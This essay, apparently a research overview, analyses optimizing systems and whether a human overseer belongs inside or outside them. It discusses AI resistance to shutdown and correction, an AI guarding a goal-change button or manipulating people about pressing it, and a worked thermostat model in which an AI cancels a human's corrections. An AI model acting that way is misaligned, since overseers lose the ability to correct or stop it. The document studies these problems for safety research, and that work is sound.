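# Placing human overseers inside or outside the boundary of an optimizing system

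## Optimizing systems and the two places for the overseer

An optimizing system is a physical system that tends to move from many starting states to a small set of end states, even when something disturbs it on the way. Alex Flint proposed this definition in *The ground of optimization* (2020), and AI safety researchers have since used it to reason about powerful machines. The definition doesn't require a system to have goals, intentions or a mind, so it includes a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley and a growing tree.

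The definition of an optimizing system is awkward to apply to an AI whose operators want to be able to change what it does or stop it. If their intervention counts as a disturbance, a system that copes well with disturbances should cope well with this one too, by carrying on despite it. But one can also treat the operators and the AI together as the system. The intervention is then part of the process by which the system reaches its end states, as steering is part of driving.

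### Flint's definition

Flint began with two seemingly unrelated uses of the word "optimization". In computer science, an optimization algorithm looks for the input that maximizes or minimizes a function. In engineering, people optimize a nail factory by getting more nails for the money they put in. He wanted to know what the two have in common as physical processes, and he found the answer in how they respond when somebody interferes with them.

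His first example is a program that finds the square root of two. It stores a current estimate, x, and adjusts it to minimize (x² − 2)², which for positive x is zero only at the square root of two. On each pass, the program computes the slope of the expression, 4x(x² − 2), multiplies it by 0.001 and subtracts the result from x. If x starts at 1, the slope is −4, so the estimate rises to 1.004. It keeps rising until the slope is almost zero, near 1.41421356. If someone uses a debugger to change the estimate to 3 partway through, the program computes a slope of 84, moves down to 2.916 and still ends up near 1.41421356. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after a change like that.

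In the second example, Flint imagines a team of builders in a sealed chamber with food, beds, lighting, materials, a blueprint, and enough instruction and incentive to do the job. Left alone, the contents of the chamber will turn into a house that matches the blueprint. If somebody comes in at night, removes a few walls and moves the timber, the builders find the damage in the morning and repair it.

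Four terms describe both cases. The configuration space is the set of all arrangements the system could be in, which here means every value the estimate could take or every way of arranging the people and materials in the chamber. The target set is the small set of arrangements the system tends to reach, here a correct estimate or a finished house. The basin of attraction is the larger set of arrangements from which the system still reaches the target set. A perturbation is a change in the system's state that its own workings don't cause, such as the overwriting of the estimate or the night visit.

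When a disturbance pushes a system out of its basin, so that it no longer heads for its old target, Flint says that the system "dies". He takes the basin of his program to be every number that the variable can hold, but the code he printed has a smaller basin. If the intruder writes in −1, the program settles on minus the square root of two. If the intruder writes in 100, the next pass overshoots to about −3,900, and the estimate grows in magnitude from there until the program fails. The builders' basin is limited too, since a thorough enough scrambling of the chamber would leave no builders.

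Many systems fail the test. Billiard balls on a table fail it because moving one ball while the others are still rolling changes where they all come to rest. A capped bottle keeps its water in but has no tendency to collect water that starts outside, so its target set is no smaller than its basin.

A critical review of *The ground of optimization* objected that the clause about perturbations is redundant, because a system still in its basin after a push will, by the definition of "basin", reach the target. The objection is sound, and it shows that a system withstands a disturbance exactly when the disturbance leaves it in its basin. Flint also wants the configuration space to be physical, so a computer's configuration is the arrangement of its atoms, not just the values of x. The program's code is then part of the state too, and someone who rewrites the code perturbs the system just as someone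 who changes the estimate does.

Flint grades optimizing systems by three measures. Robustness is how far, and in how many directions, one can push the system before it stops heading for its target set. A self-driving car recovers if somebody moves it to another spot on the road, but probably not if somebody scrambles the memory that holds its code. Duality is how fully one can split the system into a part that optimizes and a part that it optimizes. A robot moving a vase splits cleanly, but a tree, which can regrow from a stump, does not split at all. Retargetability is how easily a very small change can give the system a different target set while leaving it equally robust. Changing a few memory cells can make the robot carry the vase to another place, but no such change will make a ball roll to a different part of its valley.

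### The line around the system

Flint describes an optimizing system as "physically closed" and includes in it both the engine and the object being optimized, such as the builders and the house, or the computer and the number. He does this partly to avoid having to say which part of the system does the optimizing. Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher, had asked whether a person's liver optimizes for that person's income, since the person couldn't earn much without it. Flint rejects the question. He argues that one can ask whether the person and the surrounding economy form an optimizing system, but that asking which part does the optimizing is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

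This treatment leaves another question open, because nothing outside a strictly closed system can act on it. The user of the debugger and the intruder on the building site both act from outside, and their actions count as perturbations only because Flint left them out of the system. If the system includes the intruder as well as the builders, the nightly removal of walls becomes part of its own behavior, and the enlarged system may have no tendency to end up as a house at all.

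The boundary separates the system under study from its surroundings, and nothing counts as a perturbation until someone has drawn it. Flint's only firm advice on where to draw it is to include both the engine that does the optimizing and the object being optimized, so that nobody studies an inert object without the thing that acts on it. Otherwise he draws it to suit each example, using a cube of earth and air a hundred metres on a side for a tree, and the whole human economy and the rest of the world for a person trying to get rich. He also allows the analyst to leave the power supply outside and assume that it keeps running, so something can be outside the boundary even if the system would stop without it.

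Much AI research draws the system's boundary tightly around the machine. *Pitfalls of the agent model* (Flint, 2021) describes the usual picture, in which an agent receives observations from an environment and sends back actions, which it chooses by applying an unchanging rule to the observations. Flint calls this picture a frame, meaning a simplified way of seeing reality. It works well enough for a program that plays Atari games, but it can mislead the designers of a powerful AI. They may build in an unchanging rule because the frame has one, and then think they must either solve a long list of philosophical and technical problems beforehand or release a machine they cannot vouch for. Flint considers this a false choice because it overlooks designs whose rule can change later.

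### The overseer outside

The overseer is the person or group who may correct, redirect or stop the AI. A correction is any act by which the overseer tries to change what the AI does or aims at, and stopping it is the most extreme case. Much of the literature pictures this as somebody pressing a shutdown button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) replaces the button with a shutdown request, which people may issue by any means. This broader notion suits this report better because a correction may be just a sentence typed to the machine.

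Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made what may be called the resistance argument in a reply to Flint's essay. He first defined a capable machine in Flint's terms. A task is an environment together with a target set. An AI solves the task if placing it in that environment makes the two together an optimizing system for that target set, and it performs well if the combined system reaches the target set quickly and withstands many perturbations. An AI is more general the more tasks it can solve, and the more varied they are.

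Shah argues that as AIs become more general, people will apply them to more valuable work, and the AIs will become robust to more perturbations, possibly including our attempts to turn them off. People might then have a machine that pushes the world hard towards a target set they did not want. Shah expects that to go badly, because an outcome that misses human values even slightly may lose most of what people care about. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) uses decision theory to reach a related conclusion about an agent that treats its goal as settled and assigns no corrective value to being overruled.

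Shah's "possibly" matters because a robust system withstands only some disturbances, and it takes further argument to show that a general AI would withstand a shutdown attempt. The reasoning also depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. Shah noted in his reply that his definitions would count an accounting program as an optimizing AI, because the program and its human user together form a system that reliably arrives at correct accounts. To exclude such cases, he suggested requiring the system to be robust to perturbations in any human behaviour in the environment. An optimizing AI would then be one that brings about its target whatever the people around it do.

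Overseers can be in the same room as the machine and still count as outside the system. The analyst places them outside by treating their choices as external disturbances and asking whether the system can absorb them.

### The overseer inside

The same reply contains the other placement. Shah described an AI aligned with its user as one that, combined with the user, forms an optimizing system for doing what the user wants. Flint proposed a variation that starts with a person trying to get something done, who usually already forms an optimizing system with their surroundings. An AI is then aligned if adding it to that system leaves the target set unchanged and affects only how fast and how reliably the system reaches it.

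On this description, a correction is a step within the system. In the building site example, suppose the person who takes out a wall at night is the client, who has seen the half-built house and wants a larger kitchen. If the client is outside the system and the target is a house that matches the blueprint, the builders who replace the wall the next morning are showing the robustness that Flint's definition requires. If the client is part of the system and the target is a house the client is content with, removing the wall moved the system closer to its target, and the builders who put it back are malfunctioning.

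When the overseer is inside the system, anything that comes between the overseer and the AI counts as a perturbation, such as a false report to the overseer, a lost instruction, or a stop button with a broken wire. A robust pair would recover from these. Such recovery is close to what researchers already ask of a corrigible AI, meaning one that accepts or helps correction and does not manipulate the overseer. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* recounts that the 2015 framing of the problem by Nate Soares and colleagues included a tendency to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, when they break. This tendency is ordinary robustness if the overseer is inside the system, but it looks perverse if the overseer is outside, because the AI is then repairing the source of its own disturbances.

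One difficulty with moving the overseer inside the system is that the overseer's wishes become part of the configuration and can change. Often they should. Flint describes an engineer who sets out to build a wind monitor for paragliders. The first prototypes blow over, so the engineer makes a sturdier frame. The engineer then learns that paragliders want to know how much the wind varies as well as how fast it blows, and changes the display. Eventually the engineer concludes that the project should be a hobby and not a company. Flint doubts that the engineer had a fixed intention all along that someone could have uncovered, and an AI that had locked onto the first version of the plan would have been a poor collaborator.

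But if prototypes and paragliders can change what a person wants, so can the AI. Steven Byrnes, in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), points out that an AI could prevent its own shutdown by disabling the off button or by persuading the human not to want to press it. In the second case the overseer and the AI end up agreeing, so an analyst who checked only whether the pair reached a state that satisfied the overseer would find nothing wrong. Byrnes considers using Flint's broad notion of optimization to rule this out, by requiring that the AI not steer the human towards wanting any particular thing. He rejects the idea because he thinks an AI cannot explain something new and difficult to a person without aiming for that person to understand it, and what people believe is closely connected to what they want.

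Does placing the overseer inside or outside the system's boundary change anything besides the wording? An observer could record every signal between an AI and its overseer, and every movement either makes, without deciding whether the overseer belongs to the system. Drawing the boundary afterwards would change only which entries are labeled "perturbation". This suggests that the two descriptions differ only in vocabulary. However, engineers build machines to fit a description, and an AI that reaches its target whatever the overseer does is a different machine from one that reaches it by way of the overseer's actions.

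## Which disturbances a robust system resists

If the overseer is outside the boundary, a correction counts as a perturbation, but the resistance argument still has to show that a robust AI would withstand corrections in particular. A watch, for example, can survive water, dust and a fall from a table and still stop when its owner pulls out the crown.

Whether the conclusion holds depends on where a correction enters the system and what the machine can do about disturbances there.

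### Three routes for a correction

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint compares a ball rolling into a valley with the same scene plus an intelligent robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. Gravity alone brings the ball down from anywhere on the slopes, but a barrier will stop it, and a ball reshaped into a cube won't roll. The robot can lift the ball over the barrier and overcome many other obstacles that gravity alone can't, so Flint considers the system with the robot more robust.

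The robot also adds weaknesses, and Flint notes that microscopic changes can break this system in more ways than they could break the ball alone in its valley. One flipped bit in a memory cell that holds critical code can leave the robot inert. An equally small change can reverse a sign in its calculations, so that it works to put the ball at the highest point instead of the lowest.

Suppose a supervisor decides that the ball should not go to the bottom. She can disturb the object being optimized by carrying the ball uphill or building a wall in front of it. She can also change the target by rewriting the robot's goal, or stop the robot by switching it off. The robot can overcome the first kind of disturbance, so if she carries the ball uphill, it will bring the ball down again. But this ability does not prevent her from rewriting its goal or switching it off.

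People correct AI agents in the same ways. Someone who undoes an agent's edit to a document disturbs the object the agent is working on, and the agent may make the edit again. Someone who tells the agent to write something else changes its target, and someone who closes the session stops it. An override that replaces a single action also disturbs the object, although during training it may change what the agent learns.

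The resistance argument is therefore right about pushes on the object. An AI that is good at getting things done will tend to undo an overseer's changes to the object for the same reason that it repairs accidental damage. The argument is not enough on its own to show that the AI will also resist changes of target or stops.

### Robust systems with changeable targets

Flint treats robustness and retargetability as separate measures, and his examples supply all four combinations of high and low.

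The robot that moves a vase is robust and easy to retarget. A tree is at least as robust but much harder to retarget, because someone would have to alter the genetic code in all its cells at once to change the shape of its leaves.

The program that finds the square root of two is not very robust, because it recovers from changes to only one variable, its current estimate. But it is easy to retarget. If a programmer replaces the 2 with a 3 in the line that computes the slope, the program finds the square root of three instead and recovers from changes to its estimate just as well. The plain ball in its valley is not very robust or easy to retarget, since a barrier can stop it and somebody would have to move earth to change where it comes to rest.

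Making a machine more robust doesn't necessarily make its target harder to change. Flint saw this as an opportunity, because a person who finds the right small change can steer a powerful system towards a target they choose. The vase robot shows that a robust machine can be easy to redirect. But it has no model of the memory cells that hold its goal, so the example doesn't show whether a machine would remain easy to redirect once it understood that someone was about to change its goal.

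### The off switch and the failed server

Flint grades robustness partly by the size of the disturbance a system can absorb. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, questioned this measure in a comment on Flint's essay. Flicking an advanced AI's off switch is a tiny physical event, but it turns a powerful optimizing system into one that optimizes nothing. Ngo argued that nobody can measure the size of a disturbance in an interesting way without already knowing which parts of the system do the optimizing, and Flint had set out to do without that knowledge. Ngo would rather define optimization by the computation a system performs, such as planning towards a goal using abstractions.

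His comment is also a problem for the resistance argument. The amount of matter a disturbance moves is a poor guide to how much it affects the machine. A machine that can recover from a flood or a collapsed wall may not recover from a finger on a switch, even though the finger moves far less matter. Listing disturbances instead of measuring them avoids this difficulty, but a list gives no grounds for inferring that a system which withstands the first ninety-nine entries will withstand the hundredth.

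In Flint's robot example, the system recovers from changes to the ball but breaks when somebody changes the robot, which suggests a way to recognize the part that does the optimizing. John Wentworth, another AI safety theorist, liked this as a rule of thumb but offered a counterexample. A well-built AI should keep working when one of its servers goes down or a hard drive corrupts some data, and ideally it should tolerate minor bugs in its own source code. Flint agreed, replying that most present-day AI systems depend on computing equipment that the world around them mostly leaves undisturbed. He said he would like to see designs whose core returns to a stable configuration after damage.

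Repairs of this sort can block a correction even if the system does no planning. Suppose the ball-moving robot keeps three copies of its code and overwrites any copy that differs from the other two. This fixes a stray bit flip, but it also undoes an operator's edit to one copy of the goal, unless the operator can change all three. Engineers who protect a machine thoroughly against damage must therefore also build in a way for people to change or stop it, because the protection removes the weaknesses that once let them do so.

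### The obstacle premise

Redundant copies protect a machine without any planning, but a machine that plans could also protect itself on purpose. This possibility supplies the premise missing from the resistance argument, which is that an AI that plans and models correction as an obstacle to its target has reason to avoid correction, however it comes.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a forceful version of this premise in 2025, in the online resources to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The page *"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"* argues that solving hard problems means finding strategies nobody anticipated and getting around obstacles instead of giving up. A developer's guardrails are also obstacles whenever they make a goal harder to reach. On this view, the same kind of thinking solves difficult engineering problems and finds ways past guardrails,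 so developers cannot train for one without encouraging the other. The page applies this reasoning both to replacing an AI's goal and to turning the AI off, since either would make the AI less likely to achieve its present goal.

*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) describes the same tension from the engineer's side. Engineers want persistence because an agent that gives up at every setback is useless for a long project. But an agent makes a mistake if it treats a shutdown order or a new instruction as another setback to overcome.

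Suppose an AI assigns value R to the outcome if it keeps running and value S if somebody shuts it down. If it does nothing, the chance of a shutdown is g, and by interfering it can reduce the chance to f. Interfering then raises the expected value by (g − f)(R − S). With R at 10, S at 2, g at 0.5 and f at 0.1, the gain is 0.4 × 8, or 3.2, so an AI that maximizes expected value will interfere if doing so reduces that value by less than 3.2 in other ways. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved a more general theorem of this kind, which makes several assumptions about the agent's preferences, including that the agent doesn't care about tampering with the shutdown button in itself.

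An AI has no incentive to resist shutdown if it cannot affect the chance of being shut down, or if it would lose more than it gained by trying. Clark says that such an AI has only a regret. An AI also has no incentive to resist if it does not value running above stopping, but researchers disagree about how often that will be true.

Alexander Turner and colleagues have argued that agents will rarely prefer shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) illustrates their result with an agent that can enter a room on its left, enter a room on its right, or shut down for good. Shutdown closes off every other option, so only a very particular reward function makes it the best choice. This result concerns the range of possible reward functions, but developers do not pick from that range at random and could deliberately choose an unusual one. Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking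 AI*, defends building AIs that seek their own shutdown, which makes R − S negative. The danger is then that the AI will manipulate people into switching it off, a problem Goldstein thinks the proposal can overcome.

An AI has a similar motive to resist a change to its goal. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reprints another part of the book's online resources, about an AI with a button that switches it from one way of scoring outcomes to another. Before anyone presses the button, the AI still scores outcomes the old way, and a future in which it pursues the new score rates worse. It therefore has reason to guard the button or delete the code behind it.

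One repair is to give the AI a combined score that equals the old score if nobody has pressed the button and the new score if somebody has. The AI then has no reason to delete the code, but it does have a reason to influence whether people press the button. If the old score is easier to earn, it will try to stop them from pressing it. It will try to get them to press it, perhaps by frightening them, if the new score is easier. A designer can rescale the scores until both are equally easy to earn, but the next setback that makes the old score harder to earn will upset the balance.

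Rhys Southan argues that instrumental rationality alone gives no reason to expect an AI to preserve its goal, though he allows that there may be other reasons to expect it.

The best reply to the obstacle premise as a whole is in the philosopher David Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Thorstad points out that an AI may have many goals, possibly including respect for people's wishes, and that its preferences may depend on what people have asked of it. When his dog picks something up on a walk, the dog would rather eat it than leave it, but prefers to drop it once Thorstad has asked him to. An AI could likewise generally prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once asked. Thorstad says a request might have this effect because it is evidence that carrying on could end badly, and because an AI that cares about people's wishes will think less of a future in which it ignored them.

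So planning alone does not commit an AI to treating correction as an obstacle. But a dog that obeys when asked may still learn to eat where its owner can't see, which makes the example less reassuring. Likewise, the AI with the combined score has a conditional preference and may still try to keep people away from the button. Thorstad's point about evidence is a better answer to this problem. An AI that treats a request as evidence of danger gains nothing by blocking the request, since the danger would remain.

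Clark's theoretical result shows the same limit. Its condition that the AI see no corrective value in an override requires that the override give the AI no information about its goal and correct no error in how the AI pursues that goal. A robot certain that the ball belonged at the bottom of the valley could still have reason to welcome a stop if it knew that its map of the valley might be wrong.

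None of this settles what kind of AI people will end up building. According to the book's online resources, an AI trained to accept correction will probably learn a brittle imitation of the trait, which will fail as the AI grows more capable. Max Harms, who has written at length on corrigibility, said in the discussion of *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* that there are theoretical arguments both ways. He thinks people would basically have to test it, and he considers the test so risky that he would rather nobody built a superintelligence.

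### Telling an accident from an order

A machine loses power in the same way whether a technician pulls the plug on purpose or trips over the cable. For the machine to recover from the accident but stay off after a deliberate shutdown, something has to keep track of the cause.

Ordinary server software handles a simple version of this problem. When a process stops, a supervising program determines whether to restart it, and the process plays no part in that decision. The program restarts the process if it crashed but leaves it off if an administrator stopped it, because the administrator's command left a record.

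Some proposals for AI also single out the overseer's command. *Corrigibility Transformation*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, defines corrigible goals as those that allow changes when people request them through designated channels. It gives a method for building a corrigible version of nearly any goal without sacrificing performance. A power cut caused by a technician's foot on a cable does not come through a designated channel, so an AI with such a goal could treat it differently from one the overseer commands.

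*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models the human's stop command as a variable separate from the outcome of the task, and requires that preferences about one not depend on preferences about the other. An AI that prefers obeying to disobeying will then prefer it however well the task is going. This independence alone would still let a large enough gain on the task outweigh an act of disobedience. A non-Archimedean utility could rule this out, because it can rank obedience so far above the task that no gain on the task makes up for disobeying.

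A different approach is to make the AI neutral about how long it runs, which removes its motive to resist a stop. Carissa Cullen and colleagues have trained agents to behave like this in gridworlds, simple mazes where an agent collects coins. Their measure of neutrality is highest when every possible length of run is equally likely. In an example from *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, a run lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. Agents with ordinary training often press it to collect more coins. A neutral agent presses it only half the time, however many coins it could gain. Thorstad objects that the loss of performance has no upper limit. The approach also treats accidents and orders alike, and an agent that was neutral in this way about power cuts would leave the cable on the floor half the time.

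Keeping a record of the order solves only part of the problem. An AI that honors every stop request it receives can still keep running by making sure none arrives. Thorstad's definition of the shutdown problem therefore separately requires that the AI not try to prevent requests.

### Changing a request midway

People usually change the target of today's language-model agents by typing a message. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when that message arrives mid-task. Their benchmark, InterruptBench, uses 165 web tasks involving a shop, a map, a discussion forum, a code-sharing site and a system for managing a shop's content. They had a language model split each task into an opening request and a later message, then checked the results by hand. The later message might add a missing detail, correct a mistake in the request or retract an unnecessary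 condition.

The researchers first gave each agent only the opening request and counted its actions. They then replayed the run, inserted the message 60% of the way through and let the agent continue. They tested six models from 2025. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model completed correctly after receiving the message.

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
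| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55 | 54 | 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44 | 41 | 39 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38 | 37 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30 | 26 | 30 |
| Qwen3 | 27 | 26 | 28 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22 | 18 | 19 |

The messages clearly made a difference. Without them, Opus met the user's final wishes in 13% of the addition tasks, 2% of the revision tasks and 30% of the retraction tasks. It is less clear how much of the remaining failure comes from the interruption, because Zou and colleagues compared each interrupted run with one in which the agent never learned of the change, not with one in which it had the full request from the start. An agent may therefore have failed because it handled the change badly or because the task was too hard for it even without an interruption.

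In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to compare walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University, and the agent enters downtown Pittsburgh as the starting point. The user then asks it to start from Randyland, an art site in the city. In the failed run, the agent may acknowledge the message, but it leaves the old starting point in the form and reports times for the wrong route. The work it had already done was enough to produce that result, so it didn't need to defend its old target, though an onlooker who saw only the result might think it had resisted the correction.

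Zou and colleagues also tried sending up to three messages in one run, each with information the agent needed. Opus completed 21% of the tasks after one message and 42% after three. DeepSeek's rate fell from 21.2% after two messages to 20.6% after three. The researchers take the drop as a sign that later messages can interfere with earlier ones, but with 165 tasks, it amounts to a single task.

InterruptBench covers only changes of target and includes no instructions to stop. Other researchers have tested whether language models accept shutdown and found that some resist in some situations, though clearer instructions usually make resistance less common.

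## The same room described with the overseer outside and inside

Flint wrote that a satellite in orbit is not an optimizing system, because it has no tendency to return to its old orbit if knocked off course. A researcher at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory questioned this in comments that a colleague posted under the essay. Thin air and the pressure of sunlight constantly slow a satellite, so it will end up as burnt debris on the Earth's surface unless something pushes it out of orbit. If the debris is the target set, the satellite is an optimizing system just as a ball in a valley is, and thrusters that fire to keep it up count as perturbations.

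The satellite's operators want it to stay in its original orbit. If that orbit is the target set and the system includes the thrusters, the satellite is again an optimizing system. It moves the same way under both descriptions, but drag is now the perturbation, and the thrusters help overcome it.

The researcher found the same flexibility in Flint's billiard table. Without friction, the balls would roll until each had dropped into a pocket. An analyst who counts friction as a perturbation can therefore say that the table tends towards having every ball in a pocket, even though friction always stops the balls first. On this reading, a system can have a target that it never reaches, because something outside the boundary always stops it.

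An overseer and an AI can be related in the same way as the thrusters and the drag. An invented example is small enough to work out by hand and shows what changes and what stays the same when the boundary moves.

### One room, two descriptions

Imagine a perfectly insulated room whose temperature, x, changes only when an AI or a human heats or cools it. The AI aims for 25 degrees and the human prefers 20. At each step the AI pushes the temperature half of the way towards 25, and the human pushes it a tenth of the way towards 20. Both pushes happen at once, so

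new x = x − 0.5(x − 25) − 0.1(x − 20)

Acting alone, the AI would bring the room to 25 degrees and the human would bring it to 20. If they act together and the room starts at 20, the temperature rises to 22.5, 23.5, 23.9 and 24.06, and eventually settles at 24.17. At that temperature, the AI adds 0.42 degrees at each step and the human removes the same amount.

Suppose first that the human is outside the boundary. The system is then the AI and the room, its target is 25 degrees, and the human is a disturbance. A steady push shifts the temperature at which the room settles by twice the size of the push, because the AI closes only half of any gap at each step. The human's push of −0.42 therefore leaves the room 0.83 degrees below the target. An analyst would say that the AI resists the human's correction well, since the human wanted a change of 5 degrees and got less than one.

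Now put the human inside. The same equation can be rearranged as

new x = x − 0.6(x − 24.17)

which describes a single controller with a target of 24.17. Its strength, 0.6, is the sum of the two parties' strengths, and its target is the average of 25 and 20, weighted by those strengths. The pair meets Flint's definition of an optimizing system. It reaches its target exactly, from any starting temperature, and it recovers from a blast of cold air faster than either party would alone. Neither party wants the room at 24.17.

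Someone watching the thermometer could not tell which description the analyst had chosen, and experimenting on the room would not help. Perceptual control theory, a branch of psychology that explains behavior as the control of what an organism perceives, has a standard experiment for finding out what an organism controls. The experimenter disturbs some quantity and sees whether the organism cancels the disturbance. In an example from *Perceptual Control Theory* (2022), researchers played the sound of rushing water near some beavers, and the beavers piled mud on the loudspeaker. This suggests that beavers control the sound of running water and keep it close to zero. An experimenter who let cold air into the room would see the temperature climb back to 24.17 and correctly conclude that something was controlling it, but would not learn that there were two controllers or that both were dissatisfied.

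The theory calls a target like this one a "virtual reference signal". A lower control system in a person follows such a signal when two higher systems send it different instructions, and neither instruction is carried out. William Powers, who developed the theory, described the general case in a 1973 book that *Powers on Conflict in Control Systems* (2013) quotes at length. If two control systems act to hold one quantity at different levels, each can correct its error only by increasing the other's. Powers added that the conflict gets worse as the control systems get better. In the room, doubling the strength of both parties leaves the temperature at 24.17 but doubles their opposing pushes to 0.83 degrees a step.

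Engineers can also draw the boundary through the person. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026) models a person and an automatic system that operate the same equipment. As in the room, the equipment receives the sum of the human's command and the machine's. The model combines the states of the operator and the equipment, so the human is part of the modeled system, but the reference signal that guides the operator comes from outside. In the room, the same boundary would put the human's habit of closing a tenth of the gap inside and leave the number 20 outside.

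### Changing the AI

Moving the boundary leaves the temperature alone, but small changes to the AI can send the room to quite different places.

Suppose the AI also keeps a running total of its errors (the temperature minus 25 at each step) and adds a push of −0.1 times that total. While the room is below 25, the total becomes more negative, so the AI keeps heating harder until the temperature is back at 25. If the AI starts counting when the room is at 24.17, the temperature reaches 24.88 after ten steps and 24.99 after twenty. By then the total is close to −5, which gives a push of about 0.5 degrees a step. The human, now 5 degrees from comfort, keeps pushing −0.5 a step forever, but the AI's added push cancels it.

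Pushing harder doesn't help the human against the AI with the running total. A human who pushed five times as hard would still end up with the room at 25 degrees, and would have to take away 2.5 degrees at every step instead of 0.5. Against the original AI, the same human would bring the room down to 22.5.

This AI resists the human completely, but it has no model of the human and makes no plans. It would respond to a draft in the same way. The added term is also common in engineering. The textbook *PID Controllers, 2nd Edition* describes two motors that turn the same shaft. If each motor responds only to the current error, the shaft will normally settle at slightly the wrong speed. The standard fix is integral action, which means also responding to the accumulated error. An engineer who found the room stuck at 24.17 and didn't know about the human might add integral action as routine maintenance.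 The human could still switch the AI off or give it a new setting, because the running total only corrects errors in the temperature.

A second variation changes only the AI's target, from its own setting of 25 to the human's 20. The AI is as strong as in the original example, but both parties now push towards 20. Starting from 25, they bring the room within 0.13 degrees of 20 in four steps, while the human alone would need 35 steps. Once the room reaches 20, neither has to push.

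In a third variation, the AI goes back to aiming for 25, and both parties keep running totals of their errors, each with a weight of 0.1. The temperature settles at 22.5, halfway between the two settings. Each party still sees an error of 2.5 degrees at every step and adds it to the total, so the AI's heating and the human's cooling both grow by 0.25 degrees a step. Suppose the human can remove at most 5 degrees a step and the AI can add up to 10. If they start from the original resting point of 24.17, the human reaches the limit after about 16 steps. The AI then takes the room to 25, while the human keeps cooling at full power. If the AI had the lower limit, the room would go to 20.

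This happens in chemical plants. *Split parallel control* (Forsman, Adlouni and Skogestad, 2025) simulated two controllers that act on the same quantity through different valves. The first aimed for 50 and the second for 52, and each responded to its accumulated error. The quantity stayed at 51 while the first controller's output fell and the second's rose. When the first output reached zero, the second controller brought the quantity to 52. Practitioners call this "fighting".

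Industrial plants also use this arrangement on purpose. Forsman and colleagues describe a house with cheap hot-water heating set to 23 degrees and expensive electric heating set to 22. On a mild day the hot water holds the house at 23, so the electric heating stays off. On a very cold day the hot water reaches full power and can't keep up, so the temperature falls towards 22 and the electric heating comes on. The owner wants one of the heaters to be at its limit, because that is how the house switches between them. The same equations can describe a contest, but here they describe a sensible division of labor, because one person chose both settings and is content with either result.

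Two controllers can also work against each other even when they agree on the target. In the textbook's simulation, two motors with integral action aim for the same speed. After a brief measurement error in one controller, one motor takes much more of the load while the other acts as a brake. The same can happen in the room if the AI and the human both aim for 20 and both keep running totals of their errors. Suppose the AI's thermometer reads 2 degrees too high for ten steps and then recovers. The room returns to exactly 20, so the thermometer on the wall shows nothing wrong, but the AI keeps cooling by 1 degree a step while the human heats by 1. The textbook's remedy is to let only one controller accumulate errors.

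### Sensitivity to the overseer

The variations differ in how much the human's preference affects the room's resting temperature. A natural measure of this is the sensitivity to the overseer, which is how far the final outcome moves when the overseer's preferred outcome moves by one unit. For the room, it is the change in resting temperature when the human's preference goes from 20 to 21 and everything else stays the same.

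For the original pair, the resting temperature rises from 24.17 to 24.33, so the sensitivity is 0.17. This is the human's share of the total strength, or 0.1 divided by 0.6. If the AI keeps a running total, the room ends at 25 whatever temperature the human prefers, so the sensitivity is 0. If the AI adopts the human's setting, the resting temperature rises from 20 to 21, so the sensitivity is 1.

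| Arrangement | Room settles at | Human's push at rest, in degrees a step | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair | 24.17 | −0.42 | 0.17 |
| Only the AI totals its errors | 25 | −0.50 | 0 |
| AI adopts the human's setting | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| Both total their errors | 22.5, until one reaches a limit | Grows by 0.25 a step | 0.5, until one reaches a limit |
| Only the human totals errors | 20 | −2.50 | 1 |

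None of these numbers depends on where the boundary is, because the boundary does not appear in the equation. With the human outside, changing 20 to 21 alters the disturbance, and 0.17 is the fraction of the change that gets past the AI. With the human inside, the same change alters a part of the system, and 0.17 is that part's influence on the joint target.

An analyst who places the human outside the boundary will naturally ask whether the AI resists, while one who places the human inside will ask whose preference fixes the joint target. If the sensitivity is 0, the AI resists completely and its setting alone fixes the target. Including the human in the system therefore doesn't make a resistant AI harmless, because the human still has no influence over the enlarged system's target.

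The last row of the table shows that sensitivity depends on both the human and the AI, not on the AI alone. The AI in that row is the original one, still pushing for 25. The room goes to 20 because the human has become persistent, and the human must remove 2.5 degrees at every step to keep it there. A sensitivity of 1 can therefore mean either that the AI is helping or that the human is counteracting it. Telling the two apart requires also looking at how hard the human is working.

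Sensitivity also differs from the share of control that a designer gives each party. *Composite Nonlinear Trajectory Tracking Control of Co-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes a car whose steering angle is a weighted average of the driver's input and an automatic controller's. The design sets the weights, or "control authorities", by multiplying the two inputs and summing the product over a period of time. If the total is negative, the driver and the controller have been steering in opposite directions, and the driver gets the larger weight.

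Giving the human and the AI equal weights makes both pushes half as strong, so the room still settles at 24.17, only more slowly. If the human gets nine-tenths of the authority, the room settles at 21.79 and the sensitivity rises to 0.64. But if the AI keeps a running total, the room still ends up at 25 even when the human has nine-tenths of the authority. The AI's small weight only makes its total build up more slowly.

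An outcome that suits the overseer today doesn't guarantee that the system will respond if the overseer's preference changes. Suppose the AI copies the human's setting of 20 once and never looks at it again. The temperature goes to 20, and the human is satisfied. If the human later prefers 21, the temperature rises only to 20.17, or stays at 20 if the AI also keeps a running total. Until the human's preference changes, the temperature is the same as it would be with an AI that followed the setting continuously, so the only way to tell the two AIs apart is to change the setting or look at how they work.

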